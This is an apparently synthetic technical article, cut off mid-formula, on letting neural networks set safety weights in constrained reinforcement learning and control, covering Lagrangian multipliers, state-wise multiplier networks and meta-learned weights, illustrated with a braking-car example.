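# Risks of letting a learned network decide how much safety matters in each situation

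## What it means for a network to set the weight on safety

A safety weight is a number that sets how much safety counts against performance in a decision. Any automated system that can do damage has one, even if it is only implicit. For example, a drone that flies closer to buildings arrives sooner but hits them more often, and some setting in its software determines how close it may fly. Traditionally, an engineer chooses that setting once, before the machine goes into service. In some systems, a neural network chooses it instead, and does so again in every new situation. This weighting network takes in data such as the current speed, distances and sensor readings, and outputs a penalty, a safety margin, a filter setting or a degree of autonomy.

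Letting a network set the weight on safety is appealing because a car needs less caution on an empty motorway than outside a school, and a network can learn the difference. But it learns from examples, and the training data may contain very few of the situations in which a mistake would do the most harm.

### Reward, cost and the price between them

Much of the work on learned safety weights comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. At each moment the system is in some state s: for a car, its position, its speed and whatever lies ahead. A policy π, often itself a network, maps the state to an action. Each action earns a reward, which measures progress on the task, and may incur a cost, which measures harm or the breaking of a rule. Designers keep the two apart because they usually have a limit in mind for harm, and no such limit for progress.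 This gives the constrained decision problem, which Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, write in its usual form:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here J is the policy's expected total reward, C is its expected total cost, and d is the highest total cost the designer will accept. Both J and C are averages over many possible starting situations.

Standard learning algorithms maximise a single number, with no side conditions. The Lagrangian method folds the condition into the number:

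L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of violation. At λ = 2, a policy that exceeds its safety limit by 5 units loses 10 units of reward. If exceeding the limit brings in 12 units, the policy still gains 2 by breaking it. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that policies violate the constraint when λ is too low and become overly cautious, earning little reward, when it is too high. In theory, there is a value of λ at which the solution to the penalized problem also solves the original one, but finding it can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

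So it is common practice to adjust the price during training, by a rule known as dual ascent. Train the policy for a while at the current price, measure its average cost, then set

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where η is a small step size. The price goes up while the policy breaks its limit and comes down while there is slack. With η = 0.035, the value that Spoor and colleagues use, a cost of 40 against a limit of 25 raises λ by 0.525. If the cost then drops to 15, λ falls by 0.35. The rule still leaves the designer with choices to get wrong. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a manual page for a software library, warns that a large starting value or step size can leave the agent with little reward, and that small ones can leave it breaking the constraint.

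### A car that needs 40 metres to stop

However λ arrives at its value, it is so far one price for every state. A simple example shows why that is awkward.

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that can brake at no more than 5 m/s², the limit Ma and colleagues use in an emergency-braking test, has a stopping distance of v²/2a = 400/10 = 40 metres. If a stationary obstacle is 39 metres ahead, the car will hit it whatever the policy does. If the obstacle is 50 metres ahead, the car can still stop with 10 metres to spare, a distance it covers in half a second at 20 m/s.

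Suppose the car has a safety weight w, and its policy picks one steady deceleration a to minimize the sum of two penalties. The penalty for discomfort is a², and the penalty for a crash is w times the square of the speed at which the car hits the obstacle (zero if it stops in time). If the obstacle is D metres away, the squared impact speed is 400 − 2aD. The best choice is then a = wD, up to the point where the car just stops in time, so the smallest weight that prevents the crash is 200/D².

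| Distance to obstacle | Braking needed | Smallest sufficient weight | Result with a fixed weight of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 1 m/s² | 0.005 | stops |
| 80 m | 2.5 m/s² | 0.031 | stops |
| 50 m | 4 m/s² | 0.08 | brakes at 2.5 m/s², hits at about 12 m/s |
| 40 m | 5 m/s² | 0.125 | brakes at 2 m/s², hits at about 15 m/s |

A weight of 0.05 is ample at 80 metres and far too low at 50. The car even brakes more gently at 40 metres than at 50, because with less road left, each unit of braking reduces the impact less, and at this weight the reduction does not justify the discomfort of braking harder.

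If the car knew the road ahead with certainty, a fixed weight of 0.125 would work, and so would 100, because the penalty vanishes once the car stops and extra weight does no harm. Real cars have to act on guesses. If a dark patch 50 metres ahead has a 1 in 100 chance of being an obstacle, the expected penalty is a hundredth of what it would be for a certain obstacle. At a weight of 0.125 the car then barely brakes, so it will hit some things it could have avoided. At a weight of 8 it brakes to a standstill at 4 m/s² for every such patch, though 99 in 100 of them are shadows, and other drivers would not want to follow it.

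### What a single weight gets wrong in practice

Spoor and colleagues trained policies on eight simulated robot tasks with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, ten times each. The best value varied by task and, within a task, by cost limit. In one navigation task, tightening the limit below about 20 reduced reward a great deal, while loosening it above 20 barely increased reward. A value of λ that suits limits in one of those ranges is wrong for the other.

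*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) gives a starker comparison. Its simulated vehicle, which also can't accelerate or brake at more than 5 m/s², has to follow a weaving path that leads outside its permitted lane. With a low fixed penalty for leaving the lane, only 1.8% of test episodes were safe. With a high one, all of them were, but the typical sideways tracking error roughly doubled, from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. The extra error wasn't necessary for staying in the lane. The paper's proposed controller, which enforces the lane limit as a hard constraint, was also safe in every episode and had an error of 0.53 metres. The failure of a fixed penalty is therefore a reason to look for something better, but it isn't enough to justify putting a network in charge of the weight, because a learned penalty is only one candidate.

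Safety can collapse suddenly as the weight drops. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a network to correct a policy's actions, with a weight on predicted harm in the training objective. One test used a point moving along a line, where the reward pulls the point out of a safe stretch and its limited acceleration means it must brake early to stay inside. Among runs that started where safety was possible, 100% stayed safe at the full weight, 99.99% at half the weight and 0.01% at a quarter. The task reward went up, so anyone watching the reward alone would have taken the quarter-weight version for an improvement. On a simulated car task, by contrast, about 95% of runs were still safe at a quarter of the weight. A designer therefore cannot use the effect of one halving of the weight to predict the effect of the next.

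A scalar multiplier has a further weakness because C is an average. Ma and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the share of dangerous actions in a simulated driving task. One standard method with a single multiplier exceeded the limit in 47 of 100 test episodes, but still met it on average, at 9.8%, because lower rates in the easy episodes offset higher rates in the hard ones.

Sometimes no fixed weighting works. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves this with a patrol problem. A robot must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. It cannot stay at the base for two steps in a row. If the reward for visiting the sites is too low, the robot returns to the base whenever it can, which leaves half its time for the two sites together when they need two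 thirds. If one site has a higher reward than anywhere else, the robot stays there permanently. If the base and both sites have the same reward, every policy gets the same score, so the score doesn't favour the right one. Tossing a coin at every step produces the right behaviour, but no fixed set of rewards makes it the only best policy.

*Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that a fixed penalty weight usually cannot enforce a requirement such as safety, so the weight has to change. It can change over time, as in dual ascent, or from state to state, as in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a multiplier network outputs a separate λ(s) for each state.

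### Where the network's output acts

The most direct use of a learned weight is as the multiplier on a penalty in the objective. Penalties also appear in model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead with a model, applies the first step and plans again. The planner scores each plan by a weighted sum of goals. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control* (2024), a learning agent adjusts those weights while a full-scale autonomous vehicle follows a racing line. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026), a neural policy likewise supplies the weights online but doesn't change the model or the constraints. A large enough gain elsewhere in the sum can outweigh any finite penalty, so whatever the weights govern can still be traded away.

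A network can instead set a margin on a constraint, so that the planner works to a stricter limit than the real one and errors in its model do not cause a violation. Engineers call this constraint tightening. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) replaces the condition G ≤ 0 with G ≤ −β and chooses β from the model's uncertainty. As long as the assumed bound on prediction error holds, a plan that meets the strict condition meets the real one with a stated probability. For the car, a margin of 10 metres means planning to stop 10 metres short of the obstacle. That is just enough on a road where the car brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5, because it then needs 50 metres to stop instead of 40.

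The third possibility is a setting inside a safety filter, a mechanism that checks each proposed action and alters it if it looks dangerous. Many filters use a control barrier function (CBF), which measures distance from danger and restricts how fast the system may approach it. The decay parameter says how fast that distance may shrink. A crude filter for the car might cap its speed, in metres per second, at the decay parameter times the gap in metres. With a parameter of 0.25, the cap starts to bite at 80 metres and calls for exactly the 5 m/s² that the brakes can deliver. With a parameter of 1 it allows 20 m/s until the gap is 20 metres, by which time the car has needed its brakes for 20 metres already. Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, make this the case for adapting the parameter as the system runs: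 one value for all states may be needlessly slow in the open and leave the filter with no permissible command near an obstacle. (The scale runs backwards here. A larger decay parameter is more aggressive, so it amounts to a lower safety weight.)

Finally, the weight can be a share of control. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, compute the executed action as

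(1 − λ(s)) × the learned policy's action + λ(s) × a safe controller's action

with λ(s) between 0 and 1. This λ is a proportion, not a price. The second party need not be a controller: in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), a small network outputs the mix between a person's commands and the machine's assistance. Half-measures can be poor ones. If the car's learned policy proposes no braking, its safe controller proposes 5 m/s² and the network settles on an equal share, the car brakes at 2.5 m/s² and needs 80 metres.

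### Weights used in training and weights read at runtime

Any of these numbers can be wrong. The effect of an error depends on when the system uses the number, and two quite different cases are easily confused.

In the method of Ma and colleagues, the multiplier network appears only in the training objective, where it multiplies the output of a cost critic, a network that predicts future cost. This pushes the policy towards caution more in some states than in others. The finished policy takes only the state as input, so deleting the multiplier network after training wouldn't change how the car drives. If the network gave wet roads too little weight, the policy has learned to brake late on them, and repairing the network has no effect until someone retrains the policy. The correction network of Zhang and colleagues does run at every step, but the weight on harm is used only during training.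 A version trained with a quarter of that weight carries the error in its parameters, so an operator can't fix it by raising the weight afterwards.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a policy that takes the multiplier λ as an input alongside the state, over a range of values, and run dual ascent only in operation. The patrolling robot's multiplier for a site rises while the robot is behind on its visits and falls once it has caught up, and the robot's behaviour switches accordingly. No single one of these policies meets the requirement, but switching between them brings the average time at each site to the required third. Here λ comes from a running tally of shortfalls. If a network replaced the tally, its errors would immediately affect the machine's behaviour. Kim and colleagues point out that an overconfident network can do more harm than an overly cautious setting, since a bad update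 to a filter's parameter directly changes which commands the filter allows.

A runtime error in the safety weight can cause a crash even if it lasts only a moment and someone can correct the weight without retraining the policy. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the obstacle when its safety weight drops to zero for 0.6 seconds, then returns to full strength. The car travels 12 metres in that time. Even with full braking over the remaining 38 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

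## A Lagrange multiplier for every state

Dual ascent on a single multiplier holds a policy's average cost near a limit. If the limit has to hold in every state, each state adds a condition of its own. Ma and colleagues write the problem as

maximise J(π) subject to v(s) ≤ d for every feasible starting state s

where v(s) is the expected total future cost when the policy starts in s. A state is feasible if at least one policy can keep that cost within the limit.

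In a Lagrangian, each condition needs its own multiplier, because safety reduces reward more in some states than in others. The braking car's state is a distance and a speed, which both vary continuously, so the car needs infinitely many multipliers. Rounding states to a grid helps only in small problems. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) train simulated robots that take in at least 76 numbers at every step. With ten levels per number, a table of multipliers would need at least 10^76 entries.

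A multiplier network λ(s) replaces the table. It has a fixed number of parameters and produces a multiplier for any state, including states not seen in training. But all states share those parameters, so correcting the multiplier in one state also changes it in others.

### How to read the output

For the car at 20 m/s, the earlier table already lists the correct multipliers. If the condition is that the squared impact speed, 400 − 2aD, may not exceed zero, λ serves as the safety weight, and its correct value is the smallest weight with which the car stops in time. A perfect multiplier network would reproduce the table's column of these weights, including 0.125 at 40 metres.

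When the obstacle is 39 metres away, no multiplier is large enough to prevent a collision. Even full braking leaves a squared impact speed of 400 − 390 = 10, so dual ascent adds 10η to the multiplier at every update and the multiplier grows without limit. With no obstacle ahead, there is no collision to prevent, and the multiplier falls to zero.

| Multiplier | Intended meaning | Car at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
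| Zero | Safe, with room to spare | No obstacle ahead |
| Positive and finite | On the boundary: the policy only just meets the limit | Obstacle at least 40 m away |
| Growing without limit | No policy can meet the limit | Obstacle less than 40 m away |

The first two rows follow from complementary slackness, a standard result that at the optimum either the multiplier is zero or the policy uses up its limit exactly. The third row follows from the update rule. All three readings assume that training has succeeded. A policy that has not yet learned to brake also breaks the limit at 60 metres, and the multiplier there rises as it does at 39 metres. A large multiplier can therefore mean either that no policy could stay within the limit from that state or that this policy has not yet learned to.

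A network never outputs infinity, so someone has to choose a cut-off. Ma and colleagues treat any multiplier above 2 as infinite in their obstacle tasks. They get this figure by comparing the average size of the reward and cost gradients, and describe it as a heuristic. The cut-off would be different in a task with different rewards.

### Feasible Actor-Critic

Ma and colleagues introduced the multiplier network in 2021 as part of an algorithm called Feasible Actor-Critic. Their first obstacle was that the exact Lagrangian contains a sum over all feasible starting states, and nobody knows in advance which states are feasible. They replace the sum with an average over the starting states that training actually draws:

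L(π, λ) = average over s of [ r(s) − λ(s)(v(s) − d) ]

where r(s) is the expected total reward from s. They prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged. The average multiplies each condition by the probability of its state, and multiplying a condition by a positive number does not affect whether it holds. A state with probability zero, however, drops out of the problem altogether.

The algorithm trains a policy, critics for reward and cost, and the multiplier network side by side. The policy acts in a simulator, and a memory stores each state, action, reward and cost. The critics learn from random batches of these records. Every few steps, the policy shifts towards actions with a high value of predicted reward minus λ(s) times predicted cost. Less often, the multiplier network's parameters ξ take a step:

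ξ ← ξ + β (Q(s, a) − d) ∇λ(s)

Here β is the step size, Q(s, a) is the cost critic's prediction for taking action a in state s, and ∇λ(s) is the direction in which the parameters must move to raise the output at s. The rule is dual ascent, except that it uses the predicted cost for one state instead of a measured average. If the cost critic underestimates the cost in some state, the update lowers the multiplier in that same state.

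In the first experiments, three simulated robots had to walk as fast as possible without exceeding an average speed of 1.5. Feasible Actor-Critic earned the highest reward with all three and kept the average speed below the limit. Its lead over the next best method was sometimes small. With one robot, it earned a reward of 1,318 against 1,303.

The obstacle tasks gave a much clearer result. Robots had to reach goals or press buttons while keeping dangerous actions within the 10% limit. In the driving task, Feasible Actor-Critic broke the limit in 8 of 100 test episodes, against 47 for the best of three standard methods. In the button task, it broke the limit in 3 episodes, and the standard methods did so in 52 to 73. During training, the predicted costs for one single-multiplier method were spread evenly around the limit, so about half of the states were over it. With the multiplier network,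 most states were below it.

Reward was lower in both tasks, at 7.5 against 11.0 to 18.6 for driving and 17.1 against 18.8 to 25.7 for buttons. This is consistent with one of the paper's theorems but seems to conflict with another. If every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the limit in each state also meets it on average, so the state-wise problem allows fewer policies and its best reward cannot be higher. But under the second theorem, its best reward is at least as high. Where both theorems apply, the two best rewards must be equal, so the theorems give no reason to expect state-wise safety to increase reward.

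The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from having a multiplier per state. Feasible Actor-Critic's average rate of dangerous actions was about 6%, well below the limit, and a single-multiplier method with a limit of 6% would presumably have had fewer bad episodes too. The standard methods also used different learning algorithms. A fairer test would have changed only the multiplier.

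Ma and colleagues illustrate how to interpret the multiplier with one episode from each of two tasks. In the button task, moving blocks hemmed the robot in, the multiplier rose above 2, and the robot turned round and waited. When a block moved away, the multiplier dropped into the finite range, and it reached zero as the robot approached its goal on a clear path. They argue that they could not have learned this from the cost critic alone, because a predicted cost above the limit may come from a state where no policy can meet the limit or from a policy that could still improve. Two chosen episodes are not enough to show how often this interpretation is wrong.

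### Stricter limits with the same network

A limit of 10% still lets a robot take some dangerous actions. Yu and colleagues keep the multiplier network and change what it multiplies. In place of total future cost they use the worst violation at any future moment:

V(s) = the largest value of h along the path that starts in s

where h is positive when the system breaks the rule. If V(s) ≤ 0, the system never breaks it. Since the multiplier would grow forever in infeasible states, they cap it at a large value. With the multiplier at the cap, reward hardly counts and the policy simply makes the worst violation as small as it can. The car at 39 metres would brake fully and hit the obstacle slowly.

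In one of their tests, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that went partly outside its permitted band of altitudes. With a multiplier for each state, it learned to stay inside the band at all times and to track the circle closely where the band allowed. A policy trained with a single multiplier on total cost tracked the circle better but kept leaving the band. Yu and colleagues also prove that their algorithm converges to a local optimum if the number of states is finite and the critics learn much faster than the policy, which learns much faster than the multiplier network. Real states are continuous, and in practice the researchers only set the learning rates in that order. They also report more violations early in training, because the policy explores the edge of the safe region.

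A second variant looks only one step ahead. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety index that rises as the robot gets nearer to an obstacle and as it approaches faster. If the index is above zero, the next action must lower it. Otherwise, the next action must keep it from rising above zero. The policy can therefore learn about danger without repeatedly hitting things. The trained policies had no violations in four obstacle tasks. In simulated traffic at a junction, a cost rate of about 0.5% remained, which the paper attributes to other cars occasionally driving into the stationary vehicle.

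The guarantee behind this method requires that some action can always satisfy the condition on the index, which is hard to ensure on a motorway. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) combined a safety index with a state-dependent multiplier on a simulated three-lane road, but did not prove that the index met this requirement. The method helped, and by the end of training the policy's failure rate was less than half that of a policy with no safety constraint. But even with a multiplier for every state, over 1,000 episodes the trained policy crashed or left the road in 31% of episodes in light traffic and 54% in dense traffic.

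### Why the multipliers oscillate

Ma and colleagues report that their method oscillates and is sensitive to how the multiplier network is updated. Part of this problem also occurs with a single multiplier, because dual ascent keeps raising the multiplier while the policy is unsafe. By the time the policy has reacted, the multiplier is too high and the policy becomes overcautious. The multiplier then drifts down until the policy is unsafe again. Ma and colleagues damp this cycle by updating the multiplier network only once for every three policy updates in the obstacle tasks, and by not training it until the predicted cost comes close to the limit.

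In *State-wise Safety in Autonomous Driving via Lagrangian-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Seo (2025) reran Feasible Actor-Critic with costs that reflect how serious a violation is, instead of the original costs of 0 or 1. In the driving task, the cost fluctuated strongly throughout training. In a harder task with buttons, the policy made no progress for about 800 of 1,000 rounds. Seo suggests that the underlying learning algorithm's bonus for varied actions conflicted with the multiplier's penalty for unsafe ones.

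Seo then built a version on another learning algorithm and varied the multiplier network's settings. Reward collapsed to near zero at all but the lowest of three learning rates. When the multipliers started near 0, the policy behaved at first as if it had no constraint. It ended with higher costs than a policy whose multipliers started near 20, even though both sets of multipliers ended at similar values. Seo attributes this to the policy settling early into behavior that later penalties changed less. If that is right, a weight that is too low early in training can leave a policy less safe even after the weight rises. Starting near 20 doesn't always help, because it made training unstable in the harder task.

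A network has problems that a single number does not. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, describes two. Raising the multiplier near a hazard can also raise it in safe states nearby, and as the policy visits different states, the network can lose penalties that are still needed elsewhere. The first can happen in the car example, where updates at 39 metres push the multiplier up without limit while the network must keep it at 0.12 two metres further back.

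The update rule also goes wrong. True dual ascent adds the step size times the violation to the multiplier in each state. A gradient step changes the network's parameters instead, and the multiplier moves by whatever amount follows from that change. Suppose the violation is 5 in two states and the step size is 0.01. Under dual ascent, both multipliers would rise by 0.05. Many networks, including those of Yu and colleagues and of Seo, keep their output positive by computing it as ln(1 + e^w). If w is the only parameter behind each multiplier, one gradient step raises a multiplier of 2 by about 0.037 and a multiplier of 0.1 by less than 0.0005. The state with too low a weight is therefore corrected about 80 times more slowly for the same violation.

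### The augmented Lagrangian multiplier network

The 2026 paper proposes a method called ALaM, which changes both the penalty and the update. It writes the safety condition as F(s) ≤ 0, where F measures future violations under the current policy. An ordinary Lagrangian charges λ(s) per unit of F, however large the violation. ALaM adds a quadratic penalty with strength ρ, and after some algebra the total charge in a state becomes

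[ max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))² − λ(s)² ] / 2ρ

The slope of this expression with respect to F is max(0, λ + ρF), which is the penalty rate for further violation. Take λ = 0.3 and ρ = 2. At the limit, where F = 0, the rate is 0.3, as before. If F rises to 0.4, the rate jumps to 1.1 before the multiplier is updated. If the policy is within the limit by 0.15 or more, the rate is zero. Because the rate responds without waiting for the slow multiplier, the cycle of overshooting should weaken.

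The multiplier then moves to the price that the policy has just faced:

target(s) = max(λ(s) + ρF(s), 0)

ALaM trains the network to match these targets by regression, minimising the average squared difference between output and target. In the experiments, it takes five small gradient steps on the network after every 200 policy updates. The strength ρ grows by 1% whenever violations are too large overall, up to a maximum of 5.

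The first gradient step of the regression points in the same direction as the older update wherever the target is above zero, because the gap between target and output there is ρF(s). If the targets stay fixed, the two methods differ from the second step on, because states that have reached their targets stop contributing to the gradient while those that have fallen short still contribute. Five small steps move the network only part of the way to its targets, so how closely it follows true dual ascent depends on how well it fits them.

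The choice of F lets the method become more cautious much faster than it can become less cautious. In the experiments, F is a discounted count of future violations, which can't be negative. Under the strict limit F ≤ 0, the target would never be lower than the current multiplier, so multipliers could only go up. The experiments allow an F of up to 0.1. If F − 0.1 replaces F in the target, a multiplier can fall by at most 0.5 per round at the largest ρ, while constant violations in a state can raise its target by hundreds.

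ALaM comes with a proof that the multipliers converge and that any policy the training settles on is optimal and safe. The proof assumes that F is convex in the policy, which roughly means that a blend of two policies is never more dangerous than the two are on average. Driving easily breaks this assumption, because a car can safely swerve left or right around an obstacle, but averaging the two steering commands takes it straight into the obstacle. The paper acknowledges that the usual way of making such problems convex is hard to extend to a multiplier for every state.

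The proof also assumes exact function approximation, meaning that the network can match its targets perfectly in every state. Correcting one state would then have no side effects on others, but those side effects are the reason for building ALaM. Even under these assumptions, the multipliers converge only in the weak sense. Their average over any fixed region of states settles down, but the value in an individual state may not. The proof is a good reason to think that the targets are right, but it provides little evidence about what a trained network will output in states that were rare in its training.

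### Results on eight tasks

The case for ALaM therefore rests on its experiments. They use eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot problems, with five random seeds per task. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged walker. Depending on the task, they must reach goals, press buttons, circle inside a boundary or move fast without breaking a speed limit.

Five of the seven baselines share ALaM's underlying learning algorithm. They include a single multiplier, the multiplier network from Feasible Actor-Critic, and two methods designed to reduce oscillation. One of these two adjusts the multiplier with a PID controller, which reacts to the size, history and trend of the violation. The other is an earlier augmented Lagrangian method. Comparing ALaM with these five baselines is fairer than the 2021 comparison, because differences in the learning algorithm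 can no longer explain the results.

The single multiplier and the older network oscillated strongly. The two stabilised methods oscillated less but often ended with lower reward. In the button tasks, the single multiplier led to severe violations, while the older network was so conservative that it performed poorly. ALaM learned safe policies with high reward throughout, and had the best combination of reward and cost averaged over all eight tasks.

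The paper computes that average after rescaling each task's results so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A method can therefore look far better than the others on a task where they all performed almost equally. The ranking is informative, but an engineer can't tell from it how many collisions the new method would prevent.

An ablation tested the regression step by replacing it with the old gradient update while keeping the quadratic penalty. Training oscillated more, and both reward and safety were worse. So regression helps, even though its first step is the same as the old update. No matching test removed the quadratic penalty while keeping regression, so the penalty's own contribution is less certain.

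### What the heatmaps show

Since a multiplier network accepts any state, its developers can place a robot at every point of an arena, fix its velocity, and colour each point by the multiplier the network outputs. The ALaM paper does this for two tasks, showing the new network's results beside the older one's.

In the first task, the robot has to reach a goal without entering round hazards. At higher speeds, ALaM's multipliers rise around the hazards, because the robot needs more room to brake, and fall inside them, because a fast robot leaves sooner. The older network separates hazards from safe areas poorly, and at high speeds, which were rare in training, it rates the whole arena as high risk. In the second task, the robot circles inside a boundary. ALaM's map is symmetrical when the robot stands still, and the high values shift to the right when the robot moves right. The older network's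 map doesn't show this effect of velocity.

The maps are good evidence that, in these two tasks, the new network distinguishes hazards from safe areas at unusual speeds and the older one does not. The paper also calls the multipliers well calibrated, with strong generalisation to unseen scenarios. The maps don't establish calibration, because the multipliers could show a plausible pattern and still be too low everywhere. One could check calibration by starting the robot at each point and speed and counting violations. Ma and colleagues did something similar in 2021 for a braking car trained with a single multiplier, using about 10,000 combinations of distance and speed. Yu and colleagues compared their learned safe region with a numerical solution for a simple moving mass. The ALaM paper reports no such check for its fast robots.

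The multipliers inside the hazards also don't match their intended meaning. A robot already inside a hazard has broken the rule whatever it does next, so in theory its multiplier should grow without limit, whatever its speed. Training stops long before that, so the multiplier's final value depends on how much violation the network has added up. That value may be a useful measure of expected harm, but it no longer shows whether a safe action exists.

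High speed is also one of the easier kinds of rare situation for a network to handle. Braking distance grows steadily with speed, so a network that has learned the pattern at moderate speeds can extend it to higher ones. An icy road or a broken sensor may offer no such pattern. The older network's error was also not the most dangerous kind, since it gave safety too much weight at high speed rather than too little. And because the finished policy never consults the multiplier network, even perfect multipliers would not show how the robot itself behaves at those speeds.

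## Weights learned by an outer training loop

Meta-learning adjusts a weight according to the policy that results, whereas dual ascent adjusts it according to how far the policy is over its limit. An inner loop trains the policy under the current weight. An outer loop scores the new policy, calculates how a slightly different weight would have changed the score, and moves the weight in the better direction. The outer loop can also adjust something that affects the weight indirectly, such as the step size in dual ascent or the limit itself. In principle, designers who can't name the right weight can still find it this way, as long as they can recognise a good policy.

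*Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the calculation for a single training coefficient. Call the coefficient w and the policy's parameters θ. One inner step with step size η gives

θ′ = θ − η ∇L_inner(θ, w)

The outer loss scores θ′ on a separate batch of data, and the chain rule gives its slope with respect to w:

dL_outer/dw = (dθ′/dw) × ∇L_outer(θ′)

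The car is again travelling at 20 m/s with an obstacle 50 metres ahead. While its deceleration a is too low to stop in time, its inner loss is a² + w(400 − 100a). If a is 2, w is 0.05 and η is 0.1, one inner step raises a to 2.1. With w at 0.06, the same step would raise a to 2.2.

If the outer loss is the squared impact speed, the extra 0.01 of weight lowers it from 190 to 180, so the outer loop raises w. If the outer loss is the discomfort a², the extra weight increases it from 4.41 to 4.84, so the outer loop lowers w. The inner loop is the same in both cases, so only the choice of outer loss determines whether the car becomes more or less cautious.

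The outer loop often accounts for only the next policy update, because differentiating through a long training run takes a lot of memory. It can therefore miss slow effects, such as the lasting harm that Seo attributes to weights that are too low early in training.

### MetaL: learning how fast the multiplier moves

Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, applied this idea to a single Lagrange multiplier. They were interested in limits that a system may break at some cost, such as a cap on energy use, and not in catastrophes. Their method, MetaL, keeps dual ascent and learns its step size:

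λ ← max(0, λ + η e^k (C − d))

The outer loop adjusts k. In each round, dual ascent updates λ, and then the policy and a critic each take a step using the new λ. The critic predicts total reward minus λ times cost. The outer loss is the critic's squared prediction error on data held back from that step.

Calian and colleagues also tried two other outer losses. The policy's own loss gave the worst results, and combining it with the critic's loss did slightly worse than using the critic's loss alone. They reason that a more accurate critic leads to a better policy because the policy learns from the critic. But prediction error doesn't measure safety, since a critic that correctly predicts a crash has an error of zero.

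The update formula for k can even work against caution. If the policy is over its limit and a violation turns out worse than the critic predicted, a higher λ would make the outcome worse still and increase the critic's error. As long as the critic's own steps are small, the outer loop therefore lowers k, which makes λ rise more slowly.

The researchers tested MetaL on four simulated tasks, which were swinging up a pole on a cart and making three different robots walk. They varied how strict the limit was and how easily violations occurred, and ran training eight times for each combination. Their score was the average return minus 1,000 times the average excess over the limit.

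| Method | Return | Excess over limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 928 | 0.49 | 433 |
| Fixed multiplier of 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 | 641 |
| Fixed multiplier of 1 | 684 | 0.17 | 512 |
| Dual ascent with a fixed step size | 648 | 0.17 | 479 |
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 | 678 |

MetaL had the best score even though it exceeded the limit by more than ordinary dual ascent did, because its return was much higher. The score subtracts 1,000 per unit of excess, a penalty Calian and colleagues chose because 1,000 is also the highest possible return. With a penalty above about 3,400, the fixed multiplier of 1 would have beaten MetaL, and above about 3,700, ordinary dual ascent would have beaten it too. The ranking therefore still depends on a fixed safety weight that someone chose when writing the scoring formula.

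MetaL's advantage over a fixed multiplier also varied by task. On two of the walking robots, a fixed multiplier of 1 scored slightly higher than MetaL (851 against 843, and 837 against 828). On the humanoid robot, MetaL scored 383 and the best fixed multiplier scored 258. A designer who doesn't know which fixed value will work has a good reason to prefer MetaL.

MetaL's behaviour under an impossible limit is more worrying for safety. In one version of the cart task, no policy could both solve the task and meet the limit. As violations continued, k fell, and because the step size depends exponentially on k, the multiplier almost stopped changing. The policy then earned as much return as it could under that nearly fixed penalty. Ordinary dual ascent kept raising the multiplier, which reduced violations further but gave a poor return. MetaL's response is useful if someone set the limit too strictly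 by mistake, but it is a problem if the limit marks a real danger, because the penalty nearly stops rising while violations continue.

It may also be possible to do without the step size. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) recompute the multiplier from each batch of experience by searching over a single number. Their multiplier responds to the average cost plus a second average that gives more weight to high-return episodes. With a limit of 25, an average cost of 15 and a weighted average of 12, the sum is 27, so the penalty applies even though the average cost is within the limit. In 6 of 18 settings of a first-person visual benchmark, the method earned more reward than a human baseline while meeting the cost limit. The method still has parameters that control how strongly the multiplier responds.

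MetaL has one multiplier for all states, but Calian and colleagues also tried a variant, MeSh, in which a network sets the weighting at each step. The network takes in the state, action, reward and cost, and outputs a scale for the penalty and an offset to add to the reward. In the version they chose, the penalty for a violation could vary between 0 and 1 and the offset between −3 and 3. The network could therefore cancel the whole penalty for a violation and also raise the reward by up to 3.

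MeSh did worse than MetaL. This is only weak evidence against learned weights for individual states, because the researchers trained each MeSh version once and picked the one with the highest return. That version exceeded the limit by 0.40 and scored 439, while another exceeded it by 0.17 and scored 542.

### Meta SAC-Lag: learning the limit

In *Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues, 2024), the outer loop chooses the limit d. A cost critic estimates the chance that the policy will soon fail, and d limits the average of this estimate. The estimate discounts later failures steeply, so a failure five steps away counts 8% as much as an immediate one. The limit starts at 1, which permits anything.

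In each round, dual ascent updates the multiplier and the policy takes a step. The outer loop then scores the new policy by

λ × predicted cost − predicted reward

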